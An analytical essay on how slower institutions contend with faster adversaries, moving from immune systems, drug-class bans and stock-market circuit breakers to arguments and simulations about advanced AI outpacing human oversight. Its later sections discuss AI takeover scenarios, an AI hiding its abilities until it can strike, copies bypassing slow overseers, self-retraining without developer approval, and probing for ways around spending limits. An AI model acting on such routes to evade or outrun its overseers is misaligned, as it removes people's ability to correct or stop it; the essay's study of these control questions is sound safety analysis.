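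The defender in the new model resembles an immune system. It receives information about its surroundings, passes it along as internal signals, and responds according to fixed rules. The adversary, which resembles a population of pathogens, can raise or lower these signals to cause a response that benefits it. It has no information about what the signals mean and finds useful changes only by mutation.

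Suppose there are two signals. Under simple rules, each correct change to a signal helps the adversary a little, so it can acquire one and then the other. Under more complex rules, changing either signal alone harms the adversary, and only the right pair of changes helps. For small populations, Chastain and colleagues use these approximations for the number of generations the adversary needs:

- simple rules: 1 / (μ√N)
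- complex rules: (1/μ) × e^((N − 1)δ)

Here N is the size of the adversary population, μ is the chance of each mutation, and δ is the disadvantage of having made only one change. With 400 adversaries, a mutation chance of one in 100,000 and a disadvantage of 1%, the simple rules last about 5,000 generations and the complex rules about 5.4 million.

Complex rules lose their advantage over simple ones if the adversary's population is very large, because some members will make both of the necessary changes at once. The adversary can then defeat the complex rules even sooner than the simple ones. HIV is numerous enough to produce a given pair of mutations about every 11 days, which suggests why two obstacles may not be enough. The defender can respond by adding signals. Chastain and colleagues prove that some sets of rules grow only linearly with the number of signals, while the time needed to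 defeat them grows exponentially. In their example, the adversary gains only if it alters every signal, and altering just some of them harms it.

Nobody has shown that real immune systems benefit much from this effect. Chastain and colleagues note that mouse and human immune systems are still surprisingly similar after 75 million years of separate evolution, as they would expect if pathogens had found those systems hard to manipulate. They acknowledge that other factors may explain the similarity. The model also assumes an adversary that cannot plan. An adversary that could study the rules, or practise on a copy as the programs trained against KataGo did, would not have to survive each failed attempt.

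Complexity alone does not help either. A government's list of banned drugs may be very long, but a chemist can still get round it by changing one part of one molecule.

### Banning whole classes of drugs

Governments have usually banned drugs by name, so a chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally until the government adds it to the list. Between 2015 and 2019, China banned 25 variants of the powerful painkiller fentanyl by name, roughly one every two months, on top of six it had banned in 2015, according to TalkingDrugs' *Playing Whack-a-Mole*. International law can be much slower. The cannabis substitute HHC appeared in Europe in 2022 and came under international control in December 2025. The European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2026* lists several replacements already on sale.

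A class-wide ban covers all substances that share a chemical structure, including ones nobody has made yet. The United States adopted one for relatives of fentanyl in February 2018. China's followed on 1 May 2019, and Chinese officials said it would completely close the loopholes (Los Angeles Times, *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump*, 2019). Britain had gone further in May 2016 with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which prohibits producing or supplying any substance that affects the mind, whatever its structure, apart from listed exemptions.

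The table gives counts of newly identified substances. The American counts come from the US Government Accountability Office's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), and the British ones from the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018).

| Law | New substances before the law | New substances afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on relatives of fentanyl (February 2018) | 26 fentanyl variants from January 2016 to January 2018 | 12 fentanyl variants to July 2020 |
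| British ban on psychoactive substances (May 2016) | 4 in 2013/14, 4 in 2014/15 and 8 in 2015/16 | 8 in 2016/17 |

In the United States, the rate fell from about 12.5 new fentanyl variants a year to 4.8. The later variants were also less common. Police laboratories reported one earlier variant, acryl fentanyl, more than four times as often as all 12 later ones combined. American drug officials credit the U.S. ban with most of the decline. GAO did not establish the cause, because China's ban and other changes came at about the same time.

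The British count did not fall, but it covers only one year after the law, and the Home Office warns that its laboratories tested samples from different sources each year. The Home Office also suggests two reasons why chemists might have kept developing new drugs. An older law imposed heavier penalties for named drugs, so sellers still gained by avoiding that list. Chemists also supply the whole world, so they still had other countries' lists to avoid.

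The European agency's counts cover many countries with different laws, so they can't show whether any single ban worked. According to its earlier reports, the number of new substances fell from 101 in 2014 to 26 in 2023. It then rose to 50 in 2025. The agency attributes the long-term fall, particularly among fentanyl variants and synthetic cannabinoids (which imitate cannabis), partly to legal controls in Europe and in the countries that make the drugs.

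### What replaced the banned drugs

Drug use does not necessarily fall when fewer new drugs appear. In 2024, European authorities seized or recorded imports of a record 55 tonnes of new psychoactive substances, and five substances made up almost 90% of the total. Chemists have less reason to invent a new drug once an existing one sells well and the authorities cannot stop its supply.

The American figures show a similar problem. Seizures of fentanyl and its variants arriving from China fell from 352 in the 2018 fiscal year to ten in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Most of the fall came before China's ban, and by May 2018 there were three seizures a month. Over the same period, seizures from all countries rose from 66 to 92 a month. By July 2020, 73% came from Mexico, where criminal organisations were making fentanyl from imported ingredients. A ban on new variants could not stop them,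 because they were supplying an existing drug by a different route.

In Europe, dealers switched to different families of opioids, and nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl variants since 2019. Reuters reported that nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, almost four times as many as the year before. China had banned some nitazenes by name, but an official told China Daily that new substitutes kept appearing. Britain banned the whole class in January 2025 and China did so in July, according to the United Nations drugs office (UNODC, 2025), which had by then recorded 30 nitazenes.

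Early evidence suggests that China's ban may substantially reduce the supply of nitazenes to Europe. A third family, the orphines, could take their place. Five EU countries reported 18 deaths among people exposed to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026. Some orphines were therefore in circulation before the ban, so dealers did not have to invent a replacement from scratch.

Production can also move. After China banned all synthetic cannabinoids in 2021, the supply to Europe shrank. EUDA now sees signs that manufacturers have set up in Europe instead. In 2024, Dutch authorities seized more than 107 kilograms of one of the main compounds that had become scarce after the ban.

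Class-wide bans nevertheless slowed the contest, because chemists had to move to a new family of drugs instead of slightly changing an old one. China had been banning a new fentanyl variant about every two months, but six years passed between its bans on the fentanyl and nitazene classes. The bans gave governments more time, but the deaths from nitazenes show that they did not always use it to prevent the next drug from spreading.

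The British law had a clearer effect on shops than on the chemists who developed the drugs. At least 332 retailers closed or stopped selling the drugs. Use among adults fell considerably, especially among those aged 16 to 24, but it remained widespread in prisons and among homeless people in some areas. Street dealers took over much of the trade, and prices rose. The Home Office concluded that the law had largely achieved one of its main aims, ending open sales, but had not stopped the development of new drugs.

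### The crash of May 2010

Unlike a drug agency, a stock exchange controls the place where the contest happens. American exchanges and regulators began to use this control more after 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Their resales raised the volume, so the program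 sold faster even though there were few real buyers.

At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer, and more than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

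People could not have supervised the market at this speed. The regulators took almost five months to explain the crash, and American prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose deceptive orders had added to the pressure to sell. The five-second pause worked because the exchange had written the rule in advance, so it could react quickly without having to adapt during the crash.

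The crash is only a partial example of a conflict. Most of the firms involved were trying to make money from one another, and nobody has shown that any of them intended to bring down the market.

### Trading halts

Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares within weeks of the crash and later replaced them with price bands. For most large companies, a share may not trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Regulators also tightened an older rule for the whole market. The version in force since 2013 applies for most of the trading day and stops trading in all American shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%.

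The whole-market halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The market reopened each time without a repeat of the wild prices of 2010. Prices kept falling, and on three of the four days the index closed more than 7% down. The halts are meant to give people time to think and find buyers, so these falls do not mean that they failed. Their effect remains uncertain, because nobody can rerun those days without them.

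Trading halts can also add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund while some of its shares were not trading.

China's attempt failed within a week. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, it hit the second limit within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell at once. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, later showed in a mathematical model that a halt can make prices fall faster as they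 approach the limit.

### Deliberate delays

Unlike an emergency trading halt, a speed limit applies all the time. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price differences between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that track the same index. The typical difference lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only seven by 2011, but the profit from trading on each one hardly changed. The fastest firms got the money, so firms kept spending on faster connections to stay ahead of one another.

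The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through a long coil of optical cable. IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders without going through the coil, so when prices change elsewhere, these orders adjust before a fast trader can take advantage of the old price. Without this exception, the delay would affect everybody equally and the fastest trader would still be in front.

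Who benefits from a trading delay depends on how it is designed. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three thousandths of a second that some orders could avoid. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that the delay helped the firms posting prices on Alpha but raised trading costs in the Canadian market as a whole.

Budish and colleagues propose a more thorough change. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. Being a millionth of a second faster would then almost never matter. In a later study of London share trading, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill estimated that removing the races between fast traders would cut a major cost of trading by 17%. The estimate measures only the cost of the races, so it does not predict how traders would respond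 to new rules.

### What each method needs

An institution can block several escape routes at once only if it already has several countermeasures that work. American regulators approved the first HIV drug in 1987, eight years before three-drug treatment began, and many patients died in between. The countermeasures must also fail for different reasons. A vaccine for farmed trout and salmon lost much of its effect when a single mutation let bacteria evade several of its targets.

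A rule that covers unseen variants should depend on something the opponent cannot give up. Chemists could sell a strong opioid without fentanyl's structure, but it would still have to affect the mind, because customers pay for that effect. Britain's law is better designed in this respect because it targets the effect. However, an effect is harder to prove than a structure. American prosecutors told GAO that there is no definitive test, since testing these drugs on people would be unethical, and that juries could reach different conclusions about the same substance. Structural bans avoid this problem but can catch harmless substances. Civil rights groups knew of at least three prosecutions involving benzylfentanyl, which has no effect on the body.

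Slowing everyone down requires control over the places where they act. On 6 May 2010, the trading pause in Chicago did not cover shares in New York, which kept falling. If only one exchange imposes a delay, traders can go elsewhere. Drug agencies have the same problem on a larger scale, because a chemist can move to a country with weaker laws.

All these institutions also had time to learn from their failures. HIV did not disable the laboratories studying it, and drug dealers did not stop parliaments from meeting. An AI might try to disable the institution itself, and if it succeeded, the institution might not have eight years to find a better answer.

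### Which cases people remember

Successful institutions leave better records than unsuccessful ones. Kennedy and Read compared drugs only with vaccines now in use, which leaves out vaccines that never worked. They acknowledge that researchers may have succeeded mainly against pathogens that change little. Developers have struggled to make vaccines against HIV, hepatitis C and the common cold, partly because the viruses involved vary so much. Vaccines would look less successful if the comparison included every attempt.

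Drug laws probably suffer from the opposite bias, because people can see the new drugs that get round a ban but can't count the ones that chemists decided not to make. People also remember market crashes and forget the ordinary days on which a halt may have prevented one. HIV treatment is famous because it succeeded so dramatically, so treating it as typical of slow institutions would be a mistake.

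These contests can therefore show that a slower side sometimes wins, and how, but not how often. To estimate how often, researchers would have to list contests before knowing the results, and then count all of them, even those in which the institution gave up or ceased to exist.

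## Arguments and simulations about advanced AI

No human institution has fought an AI that thinks much faster than people and pursues its own plans. People who expect such a conflict to go badly argue from the speed of computer hardware, from analogies, and from what they think a fast mind could do. Their critics mostly use the same kinds of argument, though one critic has built a simulation.

### How much faster an AI might think

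The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the speed of computers and brains in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Joe Carlsmith repeats the figures in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A nerve cell can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can take two billion steps, about ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerves at a few hundred metres a second, and optical signals can travel at 300 million, about a million times as fast.

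These figures describe components, and estimates for whole minds are lower. One processor step accomplishes very little, and an AI may need trillions of them to write a sentence, so it would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, writes in the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives ten thousand times as a minimum. It describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at that speed and make two hundred years of progress every week.

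Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, but that much thinking produces 192 years of progress only if the scientists never have to wait for anything.

### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While he sleeps for eight hours, each employee has 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. If he takes a week to make a decision, they wait almost a year for it. Jack Clark of Anthropic retells the story in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025). In his account, the employees mean well but cannot work like this, so they find ways to bypass the executive until the company largely runs without him.

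In Aguirre's scenario, an executive loses control of his company although nobody attacks him. Speed is only part of the reason, since Aguirre also assumes that the executive can take in little information and that the company's goals drift away from his. Aguirre concludes that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligent AI. By meaningful control he means the ability to understand the AI, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

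Owners already control organisations that do more in a day than any owner could read about in a year. Shareholders may meet only once a year, but they have standing rules, auditors and the power to withhold money. Aguirre's executive could likewise rule that no large payment leaves the company without his signature. His staff would then have to wait or find a way round the rule, and the analogy doesn't show whether they could find one. Shareholders have an advantage over him, because their auditors and courts work about as fast as the managers they check. A slow overseer of a fast AI would need checks that work at the AI's speed, or limits that hold without anyone watching.

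Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also proposes slowing the AI itself, through legal caps on the computation that AI systems use while running, enforced by security features in the chips. A cap would fail if the AI could run somewhere the cap didn't apply, just as a delay on one stock exchange fails if traders can use another.

### Losing control to the pace of events

AI Impacts, a research group, sets out an argument that advanced AI could harm people, even without an enemy, by changing technology and society very quickly. People need time to make choices that are better than random. If events move fast enough, people will have almost no part in them, and a future that people did not help to choose will probably be bad for them.

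The argument covers several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier inventors produced comparable technology. AI may also speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons, or the rate at which society changes in response. Each possibility needs its own evidence. For example, trading programs that act within millionths of a second show that software can act quickly, but not how soon AI will invent a weapon.

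Katja Grace, the main author, and her colleagues list five counterarguments. One is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. This objection has weakened because AI already helps to build its own successors. Another is that the same reasoning would justify alarm about many technologies, and a third is that predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity requires strong evidence. These last two are reasons for caution about the conclusion, but neither identifies a false step in the argument.

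Another counterargument is that deliberate steering may have contributed little to the survival of civilisation. If civilisation survived mainly because of habits, markets and luck, people would lose less by losing the chance to steer it. However, habits and markets also adapt by trial and error, and very rapid change would leave less time for that too. The remaining counterargument, which applies directly to institutions, is that AI will speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them.

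### A contest without a second round

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect AI to defeat people too suddenly for them to adapt. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about an AI named Sable, which runs as many cooperating copies. According to *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable tries several tactics at each stage, and it does not matter which one works. MIRI also expects a superintelligent opponent to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively.

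Yudkowsky and Soares use the Chernobyl disaster and computer security to explain why fast processes with narrow safety margins are dangerous. Their main concern, though, is that people could not learn from a first failure with superintelligence, because nobody would survive it. If they are right, the outcome depends on what people prepared beforehand, and the time they need to devise an answer hardly matters.

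The reviewer thinks the conclusion is probably true but identifies three difficult steps in the story. Sable's copies must all work towards the same goal, Sable must gain a large lead over other AIs, and people must fail to organise a response in time. The lead over other AIs is the most relevant to speed, because an AI ten thousand times faster than people has no speed advantage over an equally fast AI. The reviewer agrees that the story would look different if Sable had rivals of similar ability.

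### Lessons that copies can share

People pass on what they learn through explanation, persuasion and training. A copy of an AI can share what it learns more quickly, by writing instructions in a file that the other copies read or a program that they run. Developers can also alter the trained network and replace every copy with the new version. MIRI reports that Bostrom counted this ease of editing among the advantages of digital minds, along with their speed.

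Suppose one member of a group of 10,000 discovers a new method. If everyone who knows it teaches one other person each day, the whole group needs 14 days to learn it. Ten thousand copies of an AI could all read the instructions within a minute. People can read instructions too, so the difference is greatest for skills that require practice. Someone who has read a manual still has to practice to become a drone pilot, while a copy of a network that can fly a drone has the skill from the start.

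The strongest reason to expect an AI to adapt faster as a group is that its copies could share what any one of them learns, which shortens the time needed both to find an answer and to spread it. But a mistaken lesson would spread just as fast, and no copy would still be using the old method and getting better results. An AI could keep some copies on the old method for comparison, but lessons would then spread more slowly.

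An opponent may plant instructions in a file that copies of an AI use to share lessons. A copy that obeys whatever it finds there is vulnerable, so it has to check where a lesson came from and whether it works. A check inside a computer may take seconds, but one that depends on events in the outside world takes as long as those events do.

### Institutions with AI of their own

If institutions also use AI, both sides may adapt quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that people start building and testing AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and decision-making before they urgently need them. It also recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI.

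*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the danger of using AI to keep pace. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, an organisation needs still more AI to keep up, and competitors overtake anyone who refuses. Armies and companies may come to depend on AI as they now depend on the power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous harm. An institution could then keep up with a hostile AI but no longer have people making its decisions.

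How much people would have to give up depends on how often the institution needs their judgement. Suppose its AI handles 99 incidents out of 100 under fixed rules, and a person spends an hour on the remaining one. The average is 36 seconds of human time per incident, but an opponent who knew the rules would try to cause incidents that take an hour.

The institution's AI must also be trustworthy. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on AIs with the wrong goals to make a superintelligence safe, and the same worry applies to relying on them for defence. If both sides used the same model, the defender would also share the attacker's blind spots.

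AIs that roughly match human experts may exist for several years before anyone builds a far more capable one. In that time, institutions could use them to repair software, rehearse emergencies and study how AIs fail. A sudden jump to superintelligence would leave no such period, which is partly why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

### Long-range plans

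In the 2022 essay *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI has a smaller advantage in long-range strategy than in short tasks, because the world is so unpredictable that extra calculation soon stops improving a forecast. They added that people could use AIs for short tasks while setting the long-term direction themselves.

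MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will eventually make better moves than humans. But a chess program has an exact model of which positions each move can lead to, and nobody has such a model of an election or a war.

A side that cannot foresee events can still do well by reacting to them sooner. But long-range plans produce evidence slowly. A party that tries a new appeal to voters may have to wait four years for the next election to learn whether it worked, and thinking faster won't bring the election forward. Speed should therefore help most in conflicts that consist of many short exchanges with clear results.

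### Waiting for tests

MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours would not develop technology 10,000 times as fast. Similarly, a car that is 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times faster, because of the traffic and the time spent in the shop.

A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

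1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the project spent thinking | Gain if thinking is 50 times faster | Gain if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 99 |

If a project is half thinking and half waiting, an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person will finish it almost as soon as one that thinks 10,000 times faster. The difference between Aguirre's figures and MIRI's therefore matters only for work that is almost entirely thought.

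Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how long the waiting can be. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on its design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Most of that time went into preparing and running trials, in which researchers had to wait for volunteers to produce antibodies and for some of the unvaccinated ones to fall ill. Designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the whole process from 342 days to 340.

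The vaccine's development is an imperfect guide to conflict. Scientists had studied related viruses for years, which helped them design it quickly, and the trials were slow partly because regulators wanted to be sure it was safe. An attacker who didn't care about bystanders could skip safety tests but would still have to find out whether its weapon worked.

MIRI replies that a fast thinker can arrange to need fewer tests. Google's programmers can try several designs a day at little cost, whereas the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. Every test would seem slow to a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, so it could plan and simulate every project the way those designers do. MIRI also expects it to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments faster than human-scale machinery.

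Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and ten one-day tests. Thinking 10,000 times faster cuts the total from 100 days to about ten. If careful planning also makes eight of the tests unnecessary, the total falls to about two. The reply therefore matters if planning can replace most tests.

Simulation can work where people already understand the physics well enough, as they do for the path of a spacecraft, but it is less likely to predict an opponent's reactions. MIRI's example of a space probe is also awkward, because the review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses it to illustrate the danger of having only one try. An AI that relied on simulation to attack human civilisation would also be launching a plan it had never tested in full.

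### Luuk's simulation

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, simulates how much intelligence speeds up discovery. His simulated agents search among 100 possible discoveries, some of which they can test only after confirming others. Most scenarios also include nine worthless ideas for every real one. An agent picks an idea, spends a fixed time testing it, learns whether it helps, and picks again.

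An agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it deliberately picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is useful, its next test succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)r.

The average number of tests per success is one divided by this probability. A more intelligent agent therefore finds its next useful idea faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of

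(β_high + (1 − β_high)r) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)r).

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a "superintelligent" agent and 0.1 for a "regular" one. If half the ideas are useful, the gain is 0.95/0.55, or 1.7. If 1% are useful, it is 0.901/0.109, or 8.3. As useful ideas become rarer, the gain approaches but cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, because even among a million worthless ideas the regular agent still picks the best one about once in every ten tests.

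The formula assumes r stays fixed, but in the simulation it changes as agents use up ideas. The measured gains still stayed below 9. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that each agent needed to make all the useful discoveries within its reach. One unit is the time for a digital test, and a physical test takes 100 units.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
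| Most knowledge available, no added worthless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many worthless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital tests with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical tests with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence brought the largest gain in the physical scenario, but progress there was still slow. Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. It wasted almost no tests, so better choices could not have helped it much. The difference between the physical and digital results mostly reflects the hundredfold gap in test times that Luuk chose at the start.

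In the scenarios with approvals, ten discoveries that many others depend on take longer to test, as if somebody had to authorise each one. With digital tests, an approval takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test. This delay reduces the superintelligent agent's gain from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that approvals slow such agents disproportionately.

That is true of the ratio but not of the time lost. Approvals add 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the regular agent's, so the gap between them grows from about 80 units to 95. An institution racing an AI would therefore gain nothing from delaying both sides. If only the superintelligent agent needed approvals, it would still finish in 51.5 units, compared with 90.3 for the regular agent. By a rough calculation, the two would finish together only if each approval took about 38 times as long as a test.

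### What the simulation assumes

The ceiling of 9 comes from the values of β that Luuk chose. He also tested a "naive" agent with a β of 0.009, which raises the ceiling to 100. The superintelligent agent was then up to 55 times as fast. Nobody has measured where an army or a ministry would fall on this scale.

The simulation also leaves out thinking time, where computers have their clearest advantage. Suppose a digital test takes one minute and the regular agent, like a person, needs 59 minutes to choose it. In the digital scenario without approvals, the regular agent would then take about 90 hours. A superintelligent agent that chose instantly would take less than 11 minutes, so its gain would rise from 8.6 to more than 500. If each test took a week, the 59 minutes would barely change the gain.

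Luuk keeps test times fixed and acknowledges that better instruments could shorten them. His agents also run one test at a time. With physical tests, the regular agent needs about 88 tests and the superintelligent one about ten. An institution with many laboratories could therefore make up some of the difference by testing several ideas at once, but not all of it, because some ideas depend on the results of others.

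The most serious omission in Luuk's model, when applied to conflict, is the lack of an opponent. Luuk states that the model does not represent competitive races. Discoveries in it keep their value forever, which counter-strategies do not. The simulation is therefore relevant to how long a side takes to find an answer, but not to who would win.

Another approach is to have two similar players compete while one is slowed down. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* proposes this for language models that play the computer game StarCraft II. A delay before each reply simulates slower thinking without changing the model. One commenter objected that a slowed player does worse than it could, because it learned the game at ordinary speed and has not learned to play well slowly. Human institutions have had centuries to develop ways of acting slowly, such as standing orders and constitutions, so the experiment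 would probably underestimate them.

### Purely digital conflict

In a purely digital conflict, an AI can test an attack on a copy of the target's software in seconds and run thousands of tests at once. It doesn't need a factory, or permission unless somebody has built in a check. Luuk accepts that his argument about slow tests is weak here. His examples of exposed systems include financial transfers at machine speed and cloud computers that anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure.

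Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop". Dangerous actions would require a physical key, or approval from several people through separate channels, so that an AI could not complete them by computation alone. He admits that companies have a commercial incentive to avoid such checks because they cause delays.

The argument from speed is strongest in digital conflict. An attacker may still have to wait for feedback, because its copy of the target may differ from the real network and a failed attempt on the real one may alert the defenders. But these delays are short compared with a drug trial, and defenders face longer delays because many owners take weeks to install a patch.

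### Adoption and permission

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, which may take decades. In fields such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. On this view, an AI's speed has little effect until people allow it to act.

An AI may need permission only once. After a company connects an AI to its bank accounts, for example, the AI can make payments at its own pace. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that competition will push organisations to grant this kind of access. An AI that breaks into a system needs no permission. Slow adoption is therefore more likely to postpone a conflict than to slow an AI down during one. The extra years would still be valuable if institutions used them to prepare.

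### False signals

A side that learns quickly can also pick up false information quickly. In the mathematical models, an opponent who knew how a fast learner adjusted could keep it switching between bad moves. An institution could try something similar against an AI, using decoys or false reports.

MIRI doubts that this would work against a superintelligence, which would notice contradictions between the lie and everything else it knew. As evidence, MIRI cites a May 2024 experiment in which Anthropic altered its AI model Claude to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Claude sometimes noticed that its replies did not make sense and tried to correct them.

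This is weak evidence about deception by an enemy. Anthropic had changed the model's internal workings to produce an absurd result, whereas a good military decoy looks like something that could well be there. The Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human player, but its estimated chance of winning stayed high until just before it lost.

A cautious AI could look for confirmation before acting, but this would slow it down. If it waits for three independent reports and one arrives each day, it cannot respond until about two days after the first, however fast it thinks. Deception can therefore help a slow institution even if the AI is never fooled.

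### Response times in 2026

The people who oversee AI take from seconds to weeks to respond. OpenAI's *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (November 2026) reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires incident reports within 15 days. The table shows how much thinking time each interval would give a faster mind.

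| Interval | For a mind 50 times faster | For a mind 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (OpenAI's halt) | 29 minutes | 4 days |
| 72 hours (New York's reports) | 150 days | 82 years |
| 15 days (California's reports) | 2 years | 411 years |

These intervals cover different parts of the response. OpenAI's 35 seconds start when somebody orders a halt, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. If noticing takes two days, a faster halt barely shortens the total response. An incident report informs the authorities but does not stop the AI, so if the danger continued, a developer would have to act long before the reporting deadline.

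Today's AI systems adapt at two different speeds. During a task, an AI agent can read an error message, change its approach and try again within seconds. But its trained network does not change, so the lesson is lost when the task ends unless somebody saves it where later copies can read it. Changing the network usually takes weeks or months, because developers have to gather data, retrain the model and test it before release.

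Lasting changes to an AI still depend largely on a human institution, the company that develops it. Saved notes and shared tools already partly get around this, because copies of the AI can use them without a new release. MIRI expects digital minds to eventually redesign themselves far faster than people can change. An AI that could retrain and replace its own copies without its developer's approval would remove the slowest step in making lasting changes.

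### When a slower overseer is fast enough

An AI can change faster than its overseers respond and still remain under control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, defines a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them:

gap = AI capability − control capacity.

If capability grows faster than control capacity, the gap between them widens. The Sienickis point out that a wider gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have a margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. They also warn that there is no agreed scale for measuring either quantity, so the formula helps organise the question but does not give a safety threshold.

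Suppose a bank's AI changes its methods every day, while an auditor reviews it every 30 days. If a separate system stops the AI from moving more than $1,000 a day, the bank can lose at most $30,000 between reviews, whatever the AI has learned. Without that limit, one bad change could empty the accounts in an hour, and even a daily review would be too slow.

It is useful to compare the harm an AI can do during one response lag with the harm the institution can survive. Institutions can improve their position by responding faster, limiting what the AI can reach, or keeping reserves. All of this assumes that the limits hold, but a sufficiently capable AI might spend the 30 days looking for a way around the $1,000 rule, and the auditor would have to discover that as well.

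### Whether machine speed would end the cycle

In the delayed game of rock-paper-scissors, a player can win most rounds through speed without ending the cycle. An AI would need more than a short response lag to escape that cycle.

An AI might find a strategy that is safe against every reply, as computers very nearly did for one form of poker. No such strategy exists for an open-ended conflict as a whole, but one might exist for parts of it. If a programmer or an AI proved mathematically that a program had no flaws of a certain kind, attacks that relied on such flaws would fail, however quickly the attacker adapted. Institutions could use such proofs too. *Control Inversion* accepts that formally verified systems, whose properties developers have proved mathematically, might in theory keep a superintelligence under control, though only with extreme care and a near-complete change in current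 practice.

An AI might instead simulate many rounds before making its first real move. According to MIRI, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days of play against itself. It could do this because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. A simulated government would contain mistakes, and an opponent could win by doing something the simulation left out. Even in Go, KataGo's practice against itself left it vulnerable to the encircling trick.

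Speed could also end the cycle by eliminating the opponent, as in the version of the game in which five straight losses put a player out. To eliminate an institution, an AI would need access to decisive means of attack and a plan that worked without a full rehearsal, and the institution would have to lack backups that could carry on. The institution might also give up because continuing took too many resources, like the slower player in FlipIt. In both cases, whether speed was decisive would also depend on what the AI could reach and how much the institution could lose without collapsing or giving up.

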